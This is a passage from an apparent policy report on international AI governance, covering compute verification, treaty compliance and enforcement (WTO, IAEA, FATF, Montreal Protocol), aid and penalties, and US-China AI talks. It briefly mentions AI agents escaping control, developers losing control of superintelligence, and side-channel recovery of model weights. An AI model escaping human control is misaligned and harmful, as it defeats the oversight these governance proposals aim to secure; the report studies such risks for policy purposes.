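Training compute seems more useful for deciding which developers to inspect than which models are dangerous. A training run of 10^26 operations is a good reason to ask for tests, but using only 10^24 is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

A company that lets inspectors into its data centre risks losing model weights worth billions of dollars, and a government risks revealing military or intelligence work. Most designs therefore try to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the underlying data. Inspectors can use hashes to check records this way. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing reruns in neutral data centres that both sides have examined and that release only the result.

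Each side must also trust the equipment. The developer may worry that an inspector's device contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector may worry that the developer has tampered with it. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the two sides never have to trust the same processor. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the developer can confirm that they receive only hashes.

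Sensors can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. Their detector worked almost as well when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so inspectors may be able to record much less detail. Someone would still have to test whether the coarser signal protects the developer's secrets.

Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, which would exempt most companies and researchers. If the same equipment can monitor and disable chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

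None of this hides where the chips are, so a chip registry, like Iran's nuclear declarations, could help an attacker choose targets. *AI 2040* bases its deal partly on that vulnerability, an arrangement AI Futures calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

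## Disputes, penalties and inducements: how regimes get states to comply

A state can keep breaking a rule after inspectors catch it. How other governments should respond depends partly on why states break rules, and scholars have disagreed about that since the 1990s.

### Help or punishment

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments rarely decide to cheat. Officials negotiate a treaty to suit their country's interests and then follow it by routine, because constantly reconsidering whether to comply would waste effort. In their view, most breaches happen because the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the promised changes take years to show results. They thought sanctions were costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

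They also admitted that nobody can measure how often states comply. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to turn that into a percentage. Even full compliance may not achieve much. Members of the whaling convention kept to its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states comply well because they mostly sign easy treaties. They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deep treaties create more temptation to cheat, so they need heavier penalties. In their model, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even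 permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

A simplified version of the logic fits in one line. A penalty deters cheating if

G ≤ p × L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection, L the yearly cost of the punishment, n its length in years, and δ the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. Suppose cheating is worth 30, punishment costs 10 a year and δ is 0.95. If detection is certain, four years of punishment are enough. If the chance is only half, it takes eight. If cheating is worth more than 190, even certain and permanent punishment fails. A government that expected a decisive advantage from an AI breakthrough might be in that position.

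Both sides can point to cases. The naval powers cheated on the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, and unclear wording cannot explain aircraft carriers that were 3,000 tons over the limit. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution also fits Chayes and Chayes's account badly, because its text was clear, the parties had enough time, and states with more political capacity complied no better than others. The ozone treaty fits their account much better.

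### How the WTO settles a dispute

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets out how a case should go:

1. The complaining member asks for talks. If these fail within 60 days, it can request a panel.
2. Members set up the panel at the second meeting at the latest, unless they all agree not to. Since the complainant would have to agree too, this is practically automatic.
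3. Three panellists, normally from countries not involved in the case, hear both sides and write a report.
4. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members. The result becomes binding unless every WTO member votes to reject it.
5. The loser gets a reasonable time to change its policy. If it does not, the two sides discuss compensation.
6. If they cannot agree, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Retaliation may not exceed the harm and must stop when the loser complies.

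A WTO dispute should take up to nine months from the creation of the panel to a final ruling, or 12 with an appeal, according to *Ablauf des WTO Streitbeilegungsverfahrens ein Schema*, a guide from the Austrian business chamber WKO.

Before 1995 the losing side could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Downs and colleagues regard the change as good evidence for their theory because governments strengthened enforcement in the same negotiations that produced much deeper cuts in trade barriers.

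The system's largest case began in 2004, when the United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus. In October 2019, an arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by up to $7.5 billion a year, nearly twice the previous record, according to USTR's *U.S. Wins $7.5 Billion Award in Airbus Subsidies Case* (2019). American officials chose tariffs of 10% on large aircraft and 25% on farm produce and other goods, though US law let them charge 100%. A year later, the EU won the right to retaliate by about $4 billion a year over subsidies to Boeing. In June 2021, both sides suspended their tariffs for five years.

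Retaliation thus helped two equals to reach a truce, but only after 17 years. WTO awards also do not normally compensate for past harm, so a government that expects to lose has an incentive to delay.

Small countries get much less out of the system. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to impose up to $21 million a year in retaliation for American restrictions on online gambling. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antigua's own shoppers, so the arbitrators allowed it to suspend protection of American copyrights and patents instead. Antigua has not used this right, and the United States has kept its restrictions.

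### Appeals to an empty court

The United States has for years blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Since 11 December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case, so the losing side can stall a ruling by appealing it. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the American delegation complained that dispute settlement "was never intended to make new rules". Some supporters of the Appellate Body agree that it sometimes went too far and often missed its deadlines.

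On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 WTO members to start filling the seats on the organization's Appellate Body. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported that at the same meeting the United States appealed to the empty body against a ruling that China had won over American clean energy tax credits. The panel had taken 16 months to reach that ruling. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States later blocked the selection process for the 100th time.

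Some members have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree that arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten will hear appeals in disputes between them. By September 2026 it had 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, including the EU, China, Japan and Britain, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled largely for the EU and against China in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

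The arrangement does not bind non-members, and its members sometimes appeal to the empty court too in disputes with them. Kanth reports that the EU and Indonesia both appealed to it in a steel dispute in November 2025, although the EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to use the arrangement instead.

AI disputes would face a further obstacle, because the main WTO treaty on goods lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security. In USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025), a filing in the tax credit case, the United States argued that invoking this exception ends the WTO's review. A WTO panel had rejected that reading in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia. When China complained in December 2022 about American controls on chip exports, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. Governments can describe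 almost any measure on frontier AI as a security measure, so an AI treaty with the same exception would have little force unless someone other than the government invoking it could judge the claim.

### North Korea and the Security Council

The IAEA's Board can cut off technical aid to a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. The General Conference can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. Only the UN Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions. Such an order requires nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

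North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Samples suggested that it had done so several times, so it might have had far more. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal.

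On 1 April the Board reported the case to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions and abstained in May, when the Council merely called on North Korea to comply. Talks with the United States achieved more. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

A second crisis began in 1994, when North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence about its past plutonium production. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring. In return, an international consortium would build two power reactors, and North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

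The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, and the consortium soon stopped the oil. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, because it had used up all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The Board referred the case back to the Security Council in February. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

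North Korea hid what it was doing, so unclear rules and lack of means do not explain its non-compliance. Penalties did not stop it, because China would not support them in time. The oil and the promised reactors secured the only long pause in plutonium production, but they did not end the programme.

Negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal found a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. If one of the main participants complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but none could veto the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could use the same voting rule, but a powerful state could still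 ignore the result.

### Lists that make banks nervous

The Financial Action Task Force has no treaty and no power to fine anyone. It gets results mainly by publishing the names of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing:

1. Experts from other countries review a country's laws and visit to see whether they work in practice.
2. Members debate the report and settle the ratings.
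3. A country that does badly normally gets about a year to improve.
4. If it does not improve enough, the task force puts it on the "grey list" and agrees a plan with deadlines.
5. The worst cases go on the "blacklist", and the task force asks all countries to take precautions or countermeasures against them. For years this list has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks react to it because dealing with a listed country means more checks and a greater risk of fines at home. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

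That estimate is very large, and listed countries often have other problems that could put investors off. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of these to control for, but they could not control for everything. An earlier study by Matthew Collin and colleagues, using records of payments between banks, found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. The evidence that grey-listing reduces the money coming in from abroad seems stronger than the evidence on how much.

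Governments care about the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. Pakistan was on it from 2018 to 2022 and was given a long plan that included prosecuting people who financed terrorism. In February 2020, days before a task force meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

The task force is gentler with the United States, its most important member. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating on knowing who really owns companies, but the task force did not put it on the grey list. Few banks could have avoided the country anyway. Better laws also don't necessarily reduce crime. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in 2020 that the whole system takes less than 0.1% of criminals' money from them.

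For AI, chipmakers and cloud companies could do what the banks do. A list of countries that fail to supervise their developers might lead these companies to check customers there more carefully, especially if they risked fines for supplying the wrong customers. Most of these companies are American or depend on American technology, so the list would work best against countries that need American suppliers.

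### Money and trade limits in the ozone treaty

The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its first targets. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund that pays these countries' extra costs. If a factory has to replace its equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, for example, the fund covers the cost of the switch but not of a general modernisation. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund. Donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

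The Montreal Protocol's trade limits put pressure on countries to join. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later they could not export CFCs to them or import products such as refrigerators that contained them. South Korea, which was expanding its CFC industry and relied on exports, joined in 1992, and the trade limits seem to have been an important reason.

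The negotiators also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the parties decided this was not feasible. Jurisdictional certification would face the same problem on a much larger scale, because it would require an import ban on goods designed with the help of AI from an uncertified country.

When a party misses a target, a committee of ten parties looks for the cause and proposes a plan. The full meeting of parties can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend rights such as trade with other parties. Russia warned in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs by the deadline the following January. Its economy had collapsed, and it clearly lacked the means to comply. The parties agreed to support international funding for Russia but also restricted its exports of the chemicals, over its objections. Russian factories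 stopped production at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

A later breach was probably deliberate, though not on a government's part. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories and tightened controls, and global emissions fell quickly without the parties having to impose a penalty.

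Downs and colleagues call the ozone treaty shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it. That fairly describes the original 50% target, but it is less convincing for the complete phase-out that the parties agreed in 1990, when they also promised the fund. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of trade limits was essential for getting nearly every country to take part. The treaty became deeper as money and penalties supported each other, so each theory explains part of its success.

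### What an AI regime could offer

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and encourages other states to share it. The IAEA provides roughly €100 million a year in technical aid, mostly for medicine, farming and power. An AI regime could similarly offer computing power, access to models, or training.

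The table compares existing and proposed funds. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund. Current AI is a foundation that governments and donors launched at the Paris summit. The Pax Silica grants, which Tanner and colleagues describe, would start with a system for tracking chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

| Source | Amount | Link to a rule |
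|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | $965 million for 2024–2026 | Helps parties meet binding phase-outs |
| IAEA technical aid | Roughly €100 million a year | Peaceful use, with safeguards on nuclear material |
| UN global AI fund | $3 billion target | No AI treaty to link it to |
| United Arab Emirates' AI programme for Africa | $1 billion pledged in 2025 | None announced |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch in 2025 | None |
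| Pax Silica grants | Three grants of $1 million to $50 million each | Supply chain security |

The sums for AI are already comparable with those for ozone, but they buy much less. At $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy 100,000 advanced AI chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide, and leave nothing for buildings or electricity. None of the AI money is conditional on following a safety rule, so a government could not lose it by breaking one.

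Demand for computing power is nevertheless strong. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 survey that found only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and 30 of these offered the kind of chips AI needs. The paper argues that cheap access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where someone can audit them, whereas denying access would drive many to smugglers and unregulated suppliers.

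Renting out computing power also avoids a weakness of the nuclear bargain, which is that a supplier cannot easily take back a reactor or the knowledge of how to run it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although some may have sought the help for that reason. A cloud company, by contrast, can close an account within minutes, and a treaty could require it to do so if the customer's country left the treaty.

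Poorer countries would have good reason to dislike this arrangement, since a supplier could also cut off their access over an unrelated dispute. The decision to suspend access could instead go to a fund with a board like the ozone fund's, where developing countries hold half the seats. The fund would still depend on the cloud companies and their home governments to carry out its decisions.

Access to models is a weaker inducement, because anyone can download the best open-weight models for free. Early access to a stronger closed model would be worth more, for instance to a government that wanted to find flaws in its own computer systems, but that value would disappear once open models caught up. Training people is useful and cheap, but nobody can take back what they have learned, so it can encourage a government to join but not to stay.

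### What it could take away

Penalties against AI developers can work because developers want access to customers. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and American companies want to sell in Europe, so the EU can put pressure on an American developer without the US government's consent. However, in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Governments would have to be willing to risk such retaliation to enforce an AI rule against an American firm.

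Cutting off chips would hurt more than closing a market, because a developer without chips falls behind. The United States has restricted chip sales to China for years. Smuggling weakens such controls but does not make them useless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than a fifth of the 29,000 needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations.

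The American chip controls are a general attempt to hold back a rival rather than a penalty for breaking a rule. They apply to China whether or not its developers test their models, so they give China no reason to test. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, describes export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. The United States could turn its chip controls into an inducement by promising more chips in return for verified compliance. But American supporters of the controls value the lead they give the United States and would not want to trade it away.

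Precise treaty limits would also lead to arguments about what they mean. Chayes and Chayes observed that detailed rules create loopholes and need interpretation. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a limit of 10^26, and then used another 2 × 10^25 to improve it. Its government could argue in good faith that these were two runs, each under the limit. A panel of technical experts could settle such a question in a few weeks, and it would be wise to consult them before discussing penalties.

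### The United States and China

Other countries are unlikely to be able to force the United States or China to comply. Both have a veto in the Security Council, and few companies would stop doing business with the United States because it was on a list of non-compliant states. The rest of the world has only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying chips or the machines that make them. But their companies also use American technology, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to cut it off.

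China and the United States can put pressure on each other. In October 2025, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States. The Airbus case also suggests that two large economies are more likely to settle when each can hurt the other.

Cold War arms control is a closer precedent than any of the large treaties. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. Chayes and Chayes consider this the only indisputable breach among the many that the United States alleged in those years. American officials raised it in the commission the two countries had set up for such complaints. They also said they would not conclude a new strategic weapons treaty while the radar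 stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and promised to dismantle the radar.

In this case the Soviet Union faced a penalty as well as persuasion, because it stood to lose a future treaty that it wanted. Persuading it took six years, but the delay did little harm because the radar was still unfinished. A forbidden training run could be over in 100 days, about as long as it takes to appoint a WTO panel. The United States and China would therefore have to agree in advance on steps that either could take within days, such as withholding the next shipment of chips or suspending its own compliance with the same limit.

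If the United States or China broke the agreement, the main penalty would probably be that the other paused its own compliance, as in many arms control treaties. This threat works only if both governments would rather keep the limit than race without it. It would not deter a government that expected to win the race, or that thought the other had already gained a lasting lead by cheating. The United States could also withhold chip shipments as a milder penalty, but only if it were already selling China advanced chips. This leverage will shrink as China learns to make better chips of its own.

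## Putting the parts together: one agency or several, and in what order

Suppose governments adopted a treaty that only required developers to report every model they train with more than 10^26 operations and have it tested before release. Even this treaty would need nearly every part of an international regime.

### One rule from start to finish

Imagine that an American company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips. At the chip speed used in the earlier example, the run takes 87 days. It might go like this:

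1. The treaty's governing body has put the 10^26 threshold in an annex, which it can change by a vote. American law makes reporting and testing a duty for companies.
2. On 1 February the company tells the US regulator where it will train the model, on how many chips and for how long. The regulator passes this on to the treaty's secretariat.
3. Training starts on 1 March. Inspectors already have a register of the chips at the site. They collect hashes of the company's records during the run and later check a sample.
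4. Training ends in late May. The American AI safety institute spends 30 days on tests that an international technical committee wrote. It also records a hash of the weights, so that the company cannot release a different model unnoticed.
5. In late June the regulator decides whether the company may release the model. The secretariat sends other governments a summary without the dangerous details.
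6. China objects that the institute gave the model too few attempts at the hacking test. A panel of technical experts from other countries reads the records and orders a retest within three weeks.
7. If the United States ignored the panel, the governing body would choose a response from a list agreed in advance.
8. In the autumn the company distils the model into a small one, using only 10^25 operations. The scientific panel reports that such models can be nearly as dangerous, and the governing body extends the rule to cover them.

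The table shows what would go wrong if one part were missing.

| Missing part | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Governing body with power to update | After two years, 10^25 operations might achieve what took 10^26, and the rule would miss it |
| Secretariat | China would learn of the run only if the United States chose to tell it |
| Standard-setting | Each country would use its own test, so a pass in one would mean little in another |
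| Inspectorate | The company could report the run as four separate jobs below the threshold |
| Dispute panel | The United States would judge China's complaint about an American test |
| Compliance mechanism | The United States could ignore the panel at no cost |
| Scientific panel | Governments would hear about the danger of small models mainly from the companies that sell them |

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme, which Russia's president admitted in 1992.

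The EU already has a fairly complete version of this system for its 27 members. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. The Commission can then evaluate the model, fine the developer and change the threshold, and the EU's courts hear any appeal. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the law's definition of a "serious incident" fits AI systems in use better than the models behind them, so a developer might not have to report an incident that caused no physical damage. The Commission has used guidelines to add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition.

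One body can hold so many powers in the EU because member states have accepted EU courts for decades. The United States and China would not give an international agency the same powers, so those powers have to be divided.

### One agency or several

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single central body with several separate ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of trade, environmental and security regimes. They found that a central body has more political weight and saves countries the cost of following many forums, a saving that matters most to small governments. But it can be slow and brittle, and it has trouble attracting many members if its rules are strict.

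Cihon and colleagues found mixed evidence on "forum shopping", in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. In the 1980s, rich countries were unhappy with the UN's intellectual property agency and moved the subject into trade talks, where they had more leverage. This produced stronger rules, though many developing countries disliked them. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having several.

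The most centralised design is probably the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. This would remove the need to compare tests between companies, but governments would still have to find secret projects. The proposal leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible.

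Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expected the opposite: a regime complex, which they describe as a "collage" of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others. They gave three reasons why this would suit AI:

- Science, access and military risks need attention at the same time, and different bodies can work on each.
- Each body can have different members. Some subjects need every country, while others may need only the few with the relevant technology.
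- Governments can start with informal agreements instead of waiting for treaties.

They also warned that, without a coordinator, the bodies might duplicate some work and leave other work undone, and dissatisfied governments might set up rival organisations. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as an example of how badly great-power rivalry can fragment a field.

Their prediction has held up well. By December 2026, AI governance included a UN panel and Dialogue, a Chinese-led organisation, a network of testing institutes and several groups of rich democracies. But these bodies overlap mostly in the easy work, such as discussion, principles and training. None of them could inspect the American company in the example or hear China's complaint.

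Several bodies could administer the example rule if they used the same definitions and had to act on each other's reports. The nuclear regime already divides its work among several bodies, but the Security Council does not have to act on the IAEA's reports. A single agency would have the same problem if its governing body could decline to act.

### Plans to halt or slow development

Three designs start from the aim of restraining frontier AI and choose their institutions accordingly.

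The strictest proposal is MIRI's draft treaty, which Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs, monitor chips, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using many current AI applications. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that further progress in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it.

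AI Futures would slow development instead of stopping it. In its "Plan A", a 2029 deal on open research delays superintelligence until 2040 and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no small group gets far enough ahead to seize power. AI Futures presents the plan mainly as a recommendation, but wrote it as a story because it thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

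That is a good test, although a story can still assume that the hardest step succeeds. Plan A requires two rivals to open their research to each other while each still has secrets worth stealing. Its supporters expect companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so a deal in 2029 could come too late by their own forecast.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) use game theory to argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

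Their first claim depends on how much a government gains by racing while the other holds back. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, a race between them at 2, racing alone at 3, and holding back alone at 0. Restraint is then the better choice if a government thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too, and inspections can raise that estimate. But if racing alone is worth 5, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, and inspections help only if they lead to penalties.

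The argument depends largely on what the winner of an AI race would get. A government has little reason to want to build superintelligence first if it expects to lose control of it, but it does have a reason if it expects lasting dominance.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China could also start talking before they agree on a design. They tried this once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them more as specialised work on AI safety and national security.

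Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, two years after the last official round (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Expectations were modest. The consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the first meeting would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

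The first meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on a regular dialogue and an emergency hotline. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent wanted the two sides to work out how to handle both AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state hackers.

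Both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The next results came in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the military promise is the only specific one Bessent described. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global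 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI rules at the same summit, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

The talks have therefore produced a promise and a channel for warnings, but no threshold, test or inspection. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides also need to decide what warrants an alert. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites more than 7,900 recorded AI incidents in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019, and few of them would justify urgently alerting a minister.

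A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Linking AI to the trade talks gives it the attention of senior officials but also exposes it to disputes about tariffs and chips. The US Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and disputes over chips remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy. If so, threatening to withhold them would give the United States little leverage.

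US-China talks may lead to rules. Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs also on the agenda.

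A deal between two powers can grow into a wider treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature the following July.

### The designs compared

| Design | Purpose | Main parts | First members | What it depends on |
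|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Let only one institution build advanced AI | Joint laboratory and a ban on others | Countries willing to pool their research | Leading countries giving up their own projects |
| Regime complex | Cover science, standards, access and security | Many separate bodies | Different for each body | Enough cooperation to prevent gaps and rivalry |
| MIRI agreement | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Compute limits, chip tracking and research bans | Coalition led by the United States and China | Political will that does not yet exist |
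| Plan A | Reach superintelligence slowly | Open research and verified limits | United States and China, then others | Agreement before either side gets too far ahead |
| Martin and Kelly | Mutual restraint at the frontier | Verification, reporting and audits | United States and China | Each government valuing restraint above winning |
| Talks first | Reduce misunderstandings and shared risks | Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Reasonably stable relations |

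Most of these designs need the consent of the same two governments. A regime complex can start without their consent, but probably could not restrain frontier training. The talks have produced more so far than any of the other options and require less of governments, but they could continue for years without limiting any model.

### How long earlier regimes took

| Regime | First proposal | Founding text | In operation | Major repair | Years from proposal to operation |
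|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | December 1953, a speech by President Eisenhower | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1997, stronger inspections | 3.6 |
| Chemical weapons | 1968, disarmament talks in Geneva | January 1993 | April 1997 | 2018, power to name attackers | About 29 |
| Ozone | 1981, start of UN work on a treaty | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1990, full phase-out and a fund | About 8 |
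| Climate | June 1988, a conference in Toronto | May 1992 | March 1994 | 2015, Paris Agreement | 5.8 |
| Aviation | September 1944, an American invitation | December 1944 | April 1947 | 1999, compulsory audits | 2.6 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The nuclear regime took 11 years if counted from the Baruch Plan of 1946, and aviation had an earlier treaty from 1919 to build on. Still, the median is about six years. At that pace, if governments first proposed a treaty organisation for AI today, it would start work in late 2032. Three and a half years have already passed since OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" in May 2023, which is as long as the real IAEA took to start work.

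The IAEA and the international aviation regime started quickly, but the IAEA didn't get strong inspection powers for 40 years, and aviation didn't get compulsory audits for half a century. The chemical weapons treaty took far longer to negotiate but had strong inspection rules from the beginning.

Regimes also built their parts in different orders. In climate, the first scientific assessment came before the treaty. The IAEA had existed for 11 years when governments signed the NPT, the treaty that now accounts for most of its inspection work. The ozone treaty set limits before it created formal assessment panels, although scientists had already been assessing the problem for years.

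### In sequence or all at once

The argument for starting with science and standards is that inspectors need rules to check against and working tests of whether those rules are met. Governments that agree on the evidence may also find it easier to agree on limits. A body created too early could lock in a bad threshold or a membership that excludes an important country, the danger Cihon and colleagues warned about.

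Some people go further and think AI needs no new international body for now, for quite different reasons:

- The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the scientific panel and a policy dialogue in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but stopped short of recommending an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement. It thought that one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.
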